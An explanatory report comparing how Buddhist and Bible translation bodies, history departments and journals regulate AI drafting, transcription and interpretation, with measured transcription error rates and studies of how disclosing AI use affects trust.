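The Tibetan Buddhist canon consists of the Kangyur, which contains scriptures attributed to the Buddha, and the larger Tengyur, mostly treatises and commentaries by later Indian masters. About 30 percent of the Kangyur and nearly all of the Tengyur still await translation. In an undated paper, 84000 acknowledges that machine drafts might reduce the cost of this work, but the attached policy rules them out for canonical texts meant for publication.

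The policy allows many other uses of AI. Translators and editors may use it to compare variant editions of a text, line up the Tibetan with the English, and help build translation memories, which store earlier translations for reuse. AI may also draft summaries, definitions of terms and metadata. Once a person has translated a text, AI may check the translation for errors, inconsistencies and omissions.

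Translators may not let AI translate any text, even an unpublished one, without a scholar's direct guidance and review. They also may not use it "as the primary resource" for deciding between divergent interpretations. For example, two old printings of an English text might differ by one letter, so that one reads "we are now free" and the other "we are not free". A program can find such differences across thousands of pages much faster than a scholar, but the scholar has to decide which reading makes sense, using the rest of the passage and the commentaries.

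The word "primary" apparently allows translators who have already reached a view to ask a model for a second opinion, but the policy doesn't specify how much weight the answer may carry. Translators who ask a model before consulting the commentaries may not realise how far the answer has already determined their interpretation.

The records that 84000 requires could help an editor notice this. Anyone who uses AI must submit a disclosure form at the end of the project. For scholarly prompts, they must also submit the full prompt, the name of the model and tool, the date and the output. An editor can then see what the translator asked and repeat the question, though the record won't show how much the answer influenced the translation. 84000 allows only tools on its approved list, and qualified translators and editors must review all AI contributions. The public learns about AI use only "where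 relevant".

84000 permits the use of AI for checking, but its own paper describes commercial language models as "highly unsuitable at present" for jobs such as flagging omissions and inconsistencies, because their performance is poor and unstable. Models have improved quickly, so that judgement may already be out of date. The policy calls for a review at least once a year.

### Why the way of translating matters to 84000

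Tibetans came to treat their translations of Indian texts as scriptures in their own right. 84000 attributes this largely to the care that went into them. Trained Tibetan translators worked alongside Indian scholars, who explained both the words of a text and the background and practice it assumed. The teams also followed established methods for proofreading and revision.

This history helps explain why sacred texts get special treatment. A translation of scripture can itself become authoritative. People memorise it and teachers build arguments on its wording, often without being able to read the original. A mistranslated medical summary may do harm sooner, but its publisher can replace it quickly.

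84000 also values translating for its effect on translators, who have often described the work as a spiritual practice that deepens their understanding, much as Brad East describes sermon study. It also worries that people who spent years mastering classical Tibetan would leave if their job became correcting machine output. Even a perfect machine draft would not address either concern. Another fear is that translators would lose the skills they need to judge a draft.

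84000's argument about reliability is less convincing as a case against machine drafts. It says that in Buddhist thought, knowledge must come from direct perception, reasoned analysis or the testimony of a reliable person. A model can't justify its translation in any of these ways, and nobody accepts professional responsibility for its output. That is a good reason not to publish unreviewed machine translations. But a scholar who has compared every line of a machine draft with the Tibetan can defend the result by reasoning from the source and take responsibility for it. The argument counts against drafts only if scholars are likely to check them less carefully than they would translate the text themselves.

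84000 also has a reputational reason for refusing machine drafts. It expects polished AI translations of Buddhist texts to multiply, and thinks its refusal will send "a strong message" about its commitment to care and authenticity. That may well earn trust among traditional communities, but it also gives 84000 an interest in the distinction between human and machine translation, much as official fatwa bodies have an interest in warning people away from chatbots.

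### In SIL's projects, AI drafts and people check

Dekker (2026), who directs language applications at SIL, describes its drafting model in *AI in Bible translation*. The model learns vocabulary and patterns from portions of scripture that a team has translated by established methods, then drafts portions that nobody has translated yet. The Bible is convenient for this kind of training because verse numbers show which passages match across languages.

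One Bible would not be enough text to train a translation model from scratch. In *The Impact of AI on Bible Translation*, Jang, a consultant who runs workshops on AI drafting for translation teams, explains that developers start with models trained on languages that have plenty of text and transfer what those models have learned to the new language.

Many teams come to the tool with a finished New Testament and want help with the Old. The New Testament has about 8,000 verses and the Old Testament about 23,000, so the model drafts nearly three times as much text as the team gave it. It also has to translate the names of things the New Testament never mentions, such as the rock badger in Leviticus's list of forbidden foods. If the team's translations contain no word for the animal, the model has to borrow a word, describe the animal or guess.

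Other languages have no New Testament on which to train a model. For these, SIL works with XRI Global, an American language technology company. Wycliffe Global Alliance's *‘That’s what good tools do’* describes how local speakers use an app to translate 8,000 selected sentences, which XRI cleans and verifies. SIL can then train a model for that pair of languages in two hours. Between early 2024 and a conference in 2025, teams used SIL's tool in more than 400 projects. Jang reports nearly 500 projects for Scripture Forge, which seems to be the same drafting service, but that figure includes projects still preparing to use it.

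Jang calls the machine's output "draft 0". A team may correct it directly, or keep it open as a reference while writing its own first draft. Some teams compare several machine drafts with source texts and commentaries. The text then goes through the usual human review, in which the community tests the translation and a specialist consultant checks its accuracy. Wycliffe Global Alliance reports that in cultures where criticising a colleague's work causes embarrassment, people may find it easier to criticise a computer's draft.

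### Starting with the source text

United Bible Societies (UBS), a worldwide fellowship of Bible societies, is warier of drafting software. Its *Quality in Bible Translation* (2023) says that work should "start with local human engagement" with the source text. Translations typically go through four stages: drafting, checking by the team, review and testing, and consultancy. The translators work into their native language, and at least one member of each team must be able to work well from the Hebrew and Greek.

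UBS refuses to translate from modern translations or to use software that adapts a translation into a related language. The committee doesn't ban AI drafting by name, but it says its principle is particularly important now that AI has arrived and other organisations are promoting technologies "based on different values". The paper still seems to be UBS's position, since UBS included it in a dossier uploaded in July 2026.

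Machine drafting probably conflicts with this principle in more than one way. A model can learn from the team's New Testament and then draft the Old only if it also has both testaments in a language it can translate from. The originals are in Greek and Hebrew, so developers will usually find it easier to pair the team's work with a modern translation in a major language. The draft would then repeat the modern translators' choices, including any that the local team might have rejected after studying the Hebrew.

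The contrast is less sharp in practice. UBS translators also keep two modern translations beside the source text, one fairly literal and one freer. Not all of them need to be able to read Hebrew or Greek, so their readings may also depend a good deal on English or French Bibles. UBS's main safeguard is that a local person, with an expert in the original languages on the team, works out what the passage means before writing anything. A team could in principle do the same before looking at a machine draft.

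| | 84000 | SIL's AI-assisted projects | United Bible Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Qualified scholars | AI, or translators using its output as a reference | Native-speaking translators, with an expert in the original languages |
| Checking | Translators and editors, with AI allowed to flag errors | The team, the community and consultants, with AI allowed to help consultants | The team, reviewers and consultants |
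| Choosing between readings | Scholars, who may not use AI as the primary resource | AI makes a first choice, which people may change | The local translation team |

The order of work also affects how much checking is enough. Where UBS consultants are confident in a team and its procedures, they often spot-check the translation instead of reading every word. UBS likes this because it leaves the main responsibility with local translators. But spot-checking relies on people having drafted carefully. Jang warns that AI drafts contain isolated errors in otherwise fluent text. Spot checks are poor at finding such errors, so teams that adopt machine drafts can't safely rely on spot checks alone. If a book of 1,000 verses contains ten serious mistakes and a consultant checks 100 verses at random, the consultant will miss all ten about 35 percent of the time.

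### Do the reasons hold up?

Both sides agree that the main danger is machine output that reads well but is inaccurate. 84000's translators and editors found that plausible output gave them a false sense of security, and Jang says that AI output is sometimes fluent at the expense of faithfulness to the source. Dekker reports that teams using AI drafts see more improvement in naturalness than in accuracy. 84000 concludes that people should write the draft, while Jang concludes that teams need training in critical evaluation and should translate a substantial amount by hand before they use AI.

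Dekker's observation suggests that an AI draft may make review easier for the community but harder for team members and consultants. Native speakers in the community are the best judges of whether a sentence sounds natural, but machine drafts already do fairly well at that. The more likely fault is a natural sentence with the wrong meaning, and the job of finding it falls mainly to the team members and consultants who can work from the source.

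Neither side supports its conclusion with a count of errors. Jang reports that workshop participants called the results "amazing", and SIL's developers describe excited teams. 84000 relies on its staff's impressions and on business research about productivity, little of which concerns translation. A useful test would give the same chapters to similar teams, with some drafting by hand and others starting from a machine draft. Consultants who didn't know which teams had used a machine would then count the errors of meaning that remained after review. The test should also record everyone's hours, because a machine draft that saves a translator a week may add two weeks to a consultant's work.

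Scarce data is one reason for 84000 to be more cautious than SIL. According to 84000, models have been trained on relatively little canonical Buddhist material and do worst with unusual words and passages. The small languages in SIL's projects have even less text, but they are the languages being translated into. The Bible itself is among the most studied books in the world, so models have plenty of material to draw on for its meaning. Speakers of a small language will also notice a clumsy phrase at once, whereas English readers can't tell when a smooth sentence misrepresents the Tibetan. Still, teams have reported natural but inaccurate drafts, which suggests that models don't always convey the Bible's meaning correctly despite all the material about it.

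84000's own translations may also be easing its shortage of data. About 70 percent of the Kangyur has now been translated, which provides much more training material than a single New Testament. A model trained on these translations might handle the remaining scriptures better than a general chatbot does. It might do less well with the philosophical treatises of the Tengyur, and it would tend to repeat earlier translators' choices even where they didn't suit the new text.

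SIL's strongest argument is speed. 84000 argues that speed alone can't justify using a technology on sacred texts, and that readers may value scriptures less if translations appear quickly and in bulk. This argument is easier to accept for people who already have some scripture in a language they read. Dekker cites June 2025 figures showing that speakers of 2,660 languages had inadequate access to scripture. A slower method also has a drawback for these speakers, because some will die before the translation is finished. Dekker still asks whether faster drafting would deprive translation teams of the effect that working closely with scripture has on them.

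Machine drafting is least useful to the groups that have waited longest for scripture. Dekker counts another 686 ethnolinguistic groups with no scripture and no translation in progress. They have no New Testament for a model to learn from, and Jang wants translators to gain experience translating by hand before they evaluate machine drafts. These groups could start with XRI's 8,000 sentences, but somebody still has to recruit local speakers and teach them to translate. Machine drafting most clearly helps communities that finished a New Testament and then found the Old Testament too daunting.

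Even for those communities, faster drafts may only shift the delay from drafting to checking. UBS expects the consultants who check translations to have a doctorate and further professional training, and faster drafting doesn't produce more of them. SIL is responding by giving consultants AI tools that compare the new translation with the original and with other trusted translations, a use Dekker expects to grow. The tools could catch omissions and contradictions that a tired reader would miss. But if the drafting and checking tools were trained on the same modern translations, they may share the same misreading, and the consultant will have to find it without their help.

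## Where do historians draw the line between reading a source and interpreting it?

Most guidance for historians lets AI transcribe a document but not decide what it shows. Transcribing also involves decisions, though. In the damaged letter where a historian supplied "pay" after "I cannot", a transcriber might read "I can now" instead if the ink has smudged. The missing word could still be "pay", but the letter would mean the opposite.

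### The American Historical Association's principles

On July 29, 2025, the council of the American Historical Association (2025) approved principles for using generative AI in history education. In a 2024 survey of the association's members, 92.6 percent of the 148 who replied said they would appreciate guidance and sample wording for course policies, and about 69 percent had already redesigned courses to limit misuse.

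The committee that wrote the principles considers blanket bans impractical and unenforceable. It wants every syllabus to say when students may use AI. It also warns that models offer certainty where the historical record has gaps, and says "expertise must precede AI reliance" because a student who doesn't know a subject can't judge a polished answer about it.

A sample table, which departments may adapt, covers twelve tasks. Eight can be acceptable and four never are.

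| What the student asks AI to do | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Summarise an article before reading it, or as a starting point for critical engagement | Acceptable without citation |
| Format footnotes | Acceptable without citation |
| Help develop ideas | Acceptable, sometimes with citation |
| Produce a starter bibliography | Acceptable if the student checks every reference and searches elsewhere too |
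| Sharpen the language of a finished essay | Acceptable without citation if the changes affect only grammar and syntax |
| Add points to an essay | Acceptable with citation if the student checks the facts and uses their own words |
| Make a historical image | Acceptable in the classroom, with a label and an explanation of how the student made it |
| Write an essay to submit as the student's own | Never acceptable |
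| Summarise a work the student hasn't read, for use in a literature review or to criticise its author | Never acceptable |
| Supply a reference that the student cites without checking the original | Never acceptable |

Three of the four bans concern scholarship that the student hasn't read. None of the twelve tasks involves transcribing, translating or analysing a primary source, such as a letter or a court record, though this work is what most distinguishes historical research from other essay writing. The Society for Science's *Use of Generative AI to Support a Research Project* adapts the table for a student science competition, which suggests that little of it is specific to history.

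Krzysztof Ruchniewicz, a historian at the University of Wrocław, considers the principles valuable but says in *AI w edukacji historycznej* (2026) that they omit the students' perspective, visual history, and public history (history for audiences outside universities). The omission of visual history is serious because models can now produce convincing photographs of events that nobody photographed. The association tells students to label the images they make, but this won't help them recognise unlabelled images made by others.

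Other historians reject the idea that teachers must accommodate AI. In *Steering a Middle Course on AI in the History Classroom*, Mark Humphries, a Canadian historian who tests models on old documents, describes essays by Mack Penner and Edward Dunsworth that urge caution and call on historians to resist AI in research and teaching. Humphries replies that historians who don't engage with the technology risk becoming irrelevant.

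The principles leave research and publication to a separate committee, which the American Historical Association set up in 2025 for a two-year term. Its ten members, who include historians and staff from two university presses, were asked to propose guidelines or professional standards. As of June 2026, the committee's web page listed no guidelines. The association had therefore not yet said whether scholars may publish an argument that rests on AI transcriptions, although it had told students whether they may use AI to format footnotes.

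### Two departments fill the gap

Some university departments have written their own guidance on research. The University of Washington Department of History's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) assesses thirteen uses of AI and recommends against seven. The University of Oxford History Faculty's *Guidance on the Use of AI by research students* (March 2026) applies to students writing research theses in history. The Washington report is a committee's advice to its own department. The Oxford guidance has more force because a student who presents AI-generated analysis as original work may face a misconduct investigation.

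| Task for AI | University of Washington Department of History | University of Oxford History Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing documents | Acceptable with careful validation and a published account of the errors | Acceptable as part of a formal research method |
| Translating from a language the researcher can read | Not recommended; a rough draft at most | Acceptable for short passages, with checks, acknowledgement and the original in a footnote |
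| Translating from a language the researcher can't read | Not recommended | Not permitted without independent verification |
| Searching a large collection | Acceptable alongside hands-on browsing | Acceptable for preliminary exploration, but AI may not select the evidence |
| Suggesting arguments | Not recommended | Not permitted |
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Acceptable, with review | Acceptable for minor errors |

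The Washington committee argues that AI can't do historical work at all, because it fits data into existing frameworks while historians create new ones, and that no amount of refinement will change this. That claim is too strong, because the committee doesn't report examining the arguments models produce to see whether any are new historical arguments.

The committee's report is more persuasive when it argues that historians come to know an archive by spending a long time with its documents, including transcribing and translating them. The committee therefore warns against handing these "low-level" tasks to language models. But it exempts optical character recognition (OCR), the long-established technology that turns pictures of text into searchable text. The report's appendix also accepts AI versions of OCR under certain conditions, and its examples include Transkribus, a program that many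 historians use to read handwriting. A historian could therefore cite the report for or against using AI to transcribe old letters.

Oxford suggests that students ask themselves how comfortable they would be getting the same help from a friend or colleague. Historians have long asked colleagues to help them read a difficult word, so transcription passes this test easily. The ban on letting AI select evidence is harder to apply. A student may use AI to look for themes in a large collection, but if a model picks out 40 letters about debt from 2,000, it has chosen most of the evidence the student will read. Examiners can ask about this in the viva, an oral examination in which the student must be able to defend every part of the thesis without AI. The faculty planned to review its guidance in October 2026.

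### How accurately do models transcribe?

Researchers can measure how well a model transcribes, which is much harder to do for an interpretation. The usual measure is the character error rate. They compare the machine's text with a correct transcription, count the characters that the machine substituted, left out or added, and divide by the length of the correct text:

character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ characters in the correct text

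If a machine transcribes "employ'd" in a letter as "employed", it gets one of eight characters wrong, a character error rate of 12.5 percent for that word. The word error rate applies the same formula to whole words, so one wrong character makes the whole word count as an error.

*Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on 50 pages of English letters, diary entries, memoranda and legal documents from 1761 to 1827, written in 33 hands. Most of the pages related to the North American fur trade. Some images were blurred or dark, as historians' own photographs often are. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the pages had ever been online. This mattered because a model might otherwise repeat a transcription from its training data without reading the handwriting. For comparison, the researchers ran the same pages through Transkribus without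 training it on any of the 33 hands.

The researchers gave every transcription a strict score, which counts any difference from the correct text, and a lenient score, which ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and modernised spelling. Under the lenient score, "employed" is acceptable for "employ'd". In late November 2025, *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (Humphries, 2025) reported results for newer models on the same documents.

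| Method | Strict error rate | Lenient error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transkribus, its best model in 2024 | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| Transkribus, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 correcting its draft | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's model, late 2025 | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The best-known figure from 2024, a 1.8 percent error rate for Transkribus and Claude together, is a lenient score. Transkribus alone scored 6.6 percent on the same measure. On the strict measure, Claude's corrections cut the error rate from 8.0 to 3.0 percent. The lenient scores from 2024 and 2025 aren't fully comparable, because in 2025 Humphries also left out ambiguous and illegible text.

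The pages in the set average about 200 words. Gemini 3 got about nine words per page wrong on the strict measure and fewer than three on the lenient one. Humphries considers this comparable to expert human typists, citing an older study in which experienced typists averaged a character error rate of 0.95 percent. Those typists were copying typewritten text, and Humphries notes that people would make more mistakes with handwriting. The comparison is plausible, but human experts did not transcribe the same 50 pages in either test.

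Results depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's strict error rate was ten times Gemini's, so a department that permits "AI transcription" without naming a model permits anything from near-professional work to barely usable text. Settings also matter, since Gemini did best with its reasoning set to the minimum, and Humphries warns that the version in Google's ordinary app is very different from the one tested. Models released since then probably make fewer mistakes. Other languages and harder scripts need their own tests, although one reader of Humphries's post reported that Gemini did extremely well with clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese handwriting.

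Humphries and colleagues have kept their test pages private so that they don't end up in future training data. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore can't examine the "correct" transcription, which itself involved editorial choices. For example, it leaves out words that the writers crossed out, though a crossed-out insult might be what most interests a historian studying a quarrel.

### Why the remaining errors matter

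Humphries found that 61 percent of Gemini 3's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, usually standard spelling, capitals or punctuation. Another 6 percent were wrong names and numbers, which are hard to predict from context.

Humphries and colleagues discuss the spelling "furrs", which a language model may change to "furs". The change doesn't matter to a historian counting pelts, but one trying to identify the author of an unsigned letter, or to work out how much schooling the writer had, may need the original spelling as evidence. Correcting it is already an interpretation of the document, because it assumes that the spelling doesn't matter.

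Older software makes mistakes that are easier to see. It might produce "furr5", which any reader would notice, while "furs" looks normal. As models improve, the errors that remain may be the hardest to notice, as with court filings.

Wrong numbers barely affect the character error rate. On a page of roughly 1,100 characters, writing 1766 for 1765 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. But that error could make a reply seem to come a year after the letter it answers, and a historian might then base a theory on the delay. If a model misreads a name, a search for that person will miss the page, and the historian may conclude that the person never appears in the collection.

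When a journal runs in order, a model can sometimes work out an unclear date from the entries around it, as a historian would. But scholarly editors usually mark a conjecture, often with square brackets, so that readers know it is one. Humphries told the model to return only the transcription, which left it no obvious way to signal doubt. Users could ask it to mark uncertain readings, though these tests don't show how well it would recognise them.

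This is also why the 0.7 percent figure is less useful here than it looks. It excludes ambiguous text, which makes sense for measuring how well a model reads clear handwriting, but ambiguous passages are where a transcriber has to interpret.

Humphries found no invented passages in Gemini's transcriptions and counted only 20 plainly wrong words out of 10,040, such as "these" for "those". Another reader of the post had seen Gemini skip whole lines. A second model might catch such an omission, but someone who reads only the transcription could easily miss it. The University of Washington Department of History wants scholars who share transcribed datasets to explain how they made and checked them, give error rates, and describe what the transcription leaves out, including physical features of the documents. Later researchers would then at least know when they need to see the originals.

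### Restoring Latin inscriptions

Aeneas, a model from Google DeepMind and several universities, was trained on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Given a damaged inscription, it suggests the missing letters, a date and a Roman province. It also retrieves "parallels", which are inscriptions with similar wording or origins. Historians have long used parallels to restore inscriptions, much as they might use a writer's earlier complaint about debts to support reading a damaged word in his correspondence as "pay".

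Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the right restoration was among the model's top 20 suggestions 73 percent of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, and 58 percent of the time when the length of the gap was unknown. Even when the right restoration is on the list, a historian may still have to pick it out of 20 candidates.

The developers also tested whether the model helps people by asking 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions to restore, date and place texts from a set of 60. The historians first worked alone, then with either the parallels or both the parallels and the model's predictions. Alone, they got 39 percent of the characters wrong in their restorations, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. Historians who had both kinds of help did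 best overall, ahead of historians alone and Aeneas alone, and their confidence rose too.

This is good evidence that the combination works, with some reservations. If the historians returned to the same inscriptions, as the description suggests, part of the improvement may have come from a second look. Greater confidence is useful only where the answer is right. The historians called the results useful starting points, which doesn't mean that they are accurate, as the sceptical writer Jason Colavito, whom Whalen quotes in The Debrief, notes. But the study also measured accuracy directly.

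A bigger problem is that researchers can score a restoration only if they know what the missing letters were, so the test gaps had to be artificial or fall where scholars already had an accepted reading. Real damage may be harder to repair. Weather wears away unusual words as well as common ones, and someone who chiselled a disgraced official's name off a monument removed the part that historians most want to recover. Names are much harder to restore than stock phrases, so the error rates may be too low for real gaps. The comparison between historians with and without Aeneas is more reliable, because both conditions used the same kind of gap.

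Historians have long argued about the date of the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. The AI model Aeneas gave a range of probabilities with a small peak around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE, matching the two main theories. This avoids ambiguity collapse, but the larger peak isn't independent evidence for the later date, since Aeneas was trained on collections that historians had compiled and dated.

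One participant said that the parallels "completely changed my perception of the inscription". The search for similar texts altered the historian's interpretation before they had accepted any predicted letters, even though such a search sounds like a job for a librarian or a search engine.

### Can historians delegate interpretation?

The case for using AI more widely starts with the amount of material. Many historians now photograph whole archival files and collect far more pages than they can read. In the experience of Humphries and colleagues, a student assistant transcribes five to seven pages a day, so 5,000 pages would take one assistant at least 700 working days. Humphries calculates that Gemini 3 could transcribe them for $50. Realistically, most of those pages will get either an imperfect transcription or none. On this view, AI extends historians' methods as library catalogues and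 keyword searches did, and the historian still chooses the question and judges the answer.

In *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025), the historian and software developer Jason Heppler calls generative AI the best OCR he has ever used and describes using Claude to turn census forms into structured data. But he argues that AI can't understand context or ambiguity, and that it can't create new knowledge because it learns only from what already exists. This last argument is weak, because historians also work from documents that already exist, and a new idea can come from putting two of them side by side.

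Heppler's own experience makes a better case. As a student, he had to write an essay on how historians had treated the economy of the American West, and the reading led him to study Silicon Valley instead of the American Indian Movement. Claude recently wrote him a reasonable essay of the same kind in about eight minutes, but he found it much less helpful than doing the reading himself. Like Pope Leo's argument about homilies, this objection would apply even if the AI's work were excellent. It is a good reason for historians to do the reading that shapes a project themselves, but it has little bearing on repetitive reading, such as going through hundreds of census forms.

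Chris Campbell, a Cambridge historian, thinks outsiders underestimate what the job involves. In July 2025, Microsoft researchers used about 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to rank occupations by "AI applicability", a measure of how far AI's abilities overlap with a job's activities. Historians came second. In *The Historian in the Age of AI*, Campbell (2025) traces the result to how the researchers described the work. An official job description lists gathering data from archives, court records and diaries, but the researchers used the broader category "gather info from various sources". They counted a task as complete if the user approved of the answer or another AI model judged that Copilot had done what the user asked, so a task could count as complete even if the history was wrong.

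This undermines the ranking but doesn't show that AI couldn't do the more specialised work. Campbell also points out that many documents exist only on paper, so somebody has to go and see them. That will protect historians less as archives digitise their collections.

Campbell's other example is a 2025 study in *Nature* of the Great Fear, a wave of rural panic in France in 1789. The researchers, none of them historians, used ChatGPT to extract information from Georges Lefebvre's 1932 book on the panic and put it into a model of how epidemics spread. They concluded that the panic spread through rational rumour, not as an emotional outburst. Campbell objects that they were far too certain for people relying on one ninety-year-old book. Carefully extracting the same details by hand would not have fixed that, because the weakness was in the researchers' choice of evidence.

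The two sides differ little on transcription. Humphries wants careful copyediting before anyone publishes Gemini's transcriptions, while Heppler sees data extraction and transcription as possible uses for AI. The harder question is what a historian may claim about 5,000 pages that nobody has read. If a search finds forty letters about debt, the historian can read them in the original and quote them safely. But a claim that debt was rare, or that no woman wrote about it, depends on the thousands of pages that the search didn't return.

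## Does disclosing AI use achieve its purpose?

Disclosing AI use helps when it tells people which parts of the work to check, but many disclosures don't do this. In academic journals, most authors who use AI seem not to disclose it. People who disclose AI use tend to lose some of their audience's trust.

Suppose a historian uses a model to search a collection of 5,000 letters, reads fewer than half of them, and claims that debt was rare in the collection. There are several reasons to disclose this. Readers may want to check the claim, and they ought to know how much of the work was the historian's own. Another scholar may want to repeat the search. The historian may also take more care with the method if they expect to describe it in print.

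How well a disclosure serves these purposes depends on what it contains. Readers told only that "the author used AI in preparing this article" can't tell whether a model corrected the punctuation or chose the evidence. "Gemini 3 transcribed all 5,000 letters, and the author checked the 40 quoted here against the originals" is much more useful, because readers know that the quotations are fairly reliable and that the claim about debt is less so. A full record of prompts and outputs would let another historian rerun the search and look for letters it missed. A declaration that the author used no AI gives readers nothing to check, but an author who makes it falsely risks punishment.

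| Type of disclosure | Warning readers | Giving honest credit | Repeating the work | Deterring careless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | Weak, because it doesn't say where to look | Weak | No help | Weak |
| Statement of tool and task | Good, if the task is specific | Good | Some help | Moderate |
| Full prompt record | Good for editors and specialists, too long for most readers | Good | The most help, while the model is available | Good, if somebody reads it |
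| Declaration that the author used no AI | None | Good, if true | Not needed | Good, if somebody can detect a lie |

### What historians have to declare

The *A.I. Policy* (2025) of Columbia's Department of History tells graduate students to state in every thesis and dissertation that they followed the department's guidance on AI, and to add, "I wrote this dissertation without the use of AI tools to create the text." The department reasons that writing is a way of thinking, so historians can't fully own ideas they haven't put into their own words.

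That sentence covers only the writing. A student who let a model choose 40 letters out of 2,000 could sign it truthfully, although the choice may have shaped the argument more than a borrowed paragraph would. Under a separate rule for research, students must discuss such tools with their advisers in advance and cite them "at all times". The same rule applies to AI used for revision, but the line between revising and creating text is unclear, because a program that rewrites a clumsy sentence has arguably created text.

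*American Archivist*, the journal of the Society of American Archivists, asks for disclosure instead of a declaration of non-use. Its editors learned in spring 2023 that authors had used ChatGPT in submitted reviews. The journal's *Generative AI in Academic Publishing* (2024) requires authors to disclose any use of AI, preferably at the start of the article. Editors may ask for transcripts of an author's AI sessions and pass them to peer reviewers. The journal bans entirely AI-generated articles but promises not to reject a submission summarily because its author used AI. The norms are "not strictly enforced". The board scheduled a review for February 2025 but has apparently not published a revision since.

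In its *AI Policy*, last updated in May 2025, History Studies expects authors to name the tool and its version, and to explain why and how they used it. The version matters to anyone who wants to repeat the work, since error rates differed tenfold among the models Humphries tested on old handwriting. But the journal prefers to put the disclosure in the methods section or the acknowledgements, and few readers check the acknowledgements for warnings.

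### Should a pastor tell the congregation?

Few churches have a policy on AI, so pastors mostly argue about disclosure as a question of personal honesty. *A Quarter of Pastors Let AI Write Their Sermons* (Fuller, 2026) describes an interview with the philosopher Christian Miller, who considers an AI-written sermon plagiarism if the congregation doesn't know. Fuller, a podcaster, objected with examples such as reprinted sermons by John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, and letters that other people wrote in the apostle Paul's name.

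Plagiarism usually wrongs the person whose words were taken. Nobody has quite that complaint when a model writes a sermon, so the main wrong must be misleading the listeners. Whether they are misled depends on what they assume about who wrote it. A congregation that knows its minister is reading Wesley aloud isn't misled, so the Wesley example doesn't contradict Miller's position. The letters in Paul's name are harder for him to explain, because churches treat them as scripture even though their first readers may have been wrong about who wrote them.

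The Washington Times (2026) interviewed two members of an Indiana congregation who disagreed about whether their pastor, who uses AI to help write sermons, should disclose small uses of it. One thought he didn't need to. The other often uses AI himself but wanted the pastor to disclose even small uses. ChurchLeaders' *Sermon Prep in the Age of AI* takes the middle position that congregations may not need to hear about every tool but do deserve integrity. Miller similarly advised Fuller to get help with the form of a sermon but own its substance.

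Carey Nieuwhof, who tells pastors to write the first draft themselves, says in *The latest on Christians, Pastors and AI* that pastors who aren't comfortable sharing how they use AI are probably overusing it. Pastors can apply this test in private, so it might deter even one who never discloses anything. But discomfort is an unreliable sign of overuse. A pastor who sees nothing wrong with preaching an AI-written sermon will pass, while one who used AI only to fix the grammar may fail for fear of how people will react. Experiments on trust suggest that this fear is reasonable.

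### Does disclosure cost trust?

Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared people and organisations that disclosed AI use with others that didn't. In all thirteen experiments, those that disclosed it were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Ober also reports that investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less.

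According to Glessmer (2025), a lecturer who blogged about the paper, some students in the grading experiment heard that the professor had used AI, some heard that a teaching assistant had helped, and others heard nothing about help. Students trusted the professor least when they heard about AI, so the problem wasn't simply that the professor had handed over the work.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even among people who often used AI themselves. The drop was smaller among people with a favourable attitude to technology. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

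In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half then learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group.

That gap is 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had seen no disclosure would report more trust about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if disclosure made no difference. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87. A second experiment with the same design confirmed the pattern. But many people would think it callous to let a chatbot write a dismissal letter, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a historian who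 admits to using AI for transcription.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides independent and much larger evidence. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, people rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 percent (Cohen's d = 0.24), and the penalty was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The researchers tried several ways to reduce it, and none worked. The penalty therefore looks real but fairly small, at least for creative writing.

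Few studies have looked at the professions that interpret texts, and most of those compare a person with a machine. Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion* describes an experiment in which 274 American Christians read a sermon online. The researchers told half of them that a preacher had written it and the other half that an advanced AI program had. Those who were told it was AI-written found it less credible, because they thought a program had less capacity to think or feel. In a Taoist temple in Singapore, people who heard a robot deliver a sermon found it less credible and donated less than people who heard a priest deliver the same one. These results support Pope Leo's view of what parishioners want from a homily. They don't show how a congregation would treat a minister who wrote most of a sermon and admitted to some help from AI.

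Evidence on legal advice points the other way, though it too compares a machine with a professional. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) tested advice from ChatGPT and British lawyers on traffic, planning and property law. In one experiment, half the participants knew which advice came from which source. The main finding was that people could tell the two apart but still favoured the model's advice.

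Readers seem to judge whether a human or a machine translated a text by how good they think it is. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers who saw one excerpt at a time identified its origin correctly in 34 of 60 cases, no better than guessing. After comparing a human and a machine version of the same passage, in 28 of 30 cases they believed the version they preferred was the human one. All 11 readers who preferred the machine version thought a human had translated it. A label would have corrected them, but it might also have changed which version they preferred.

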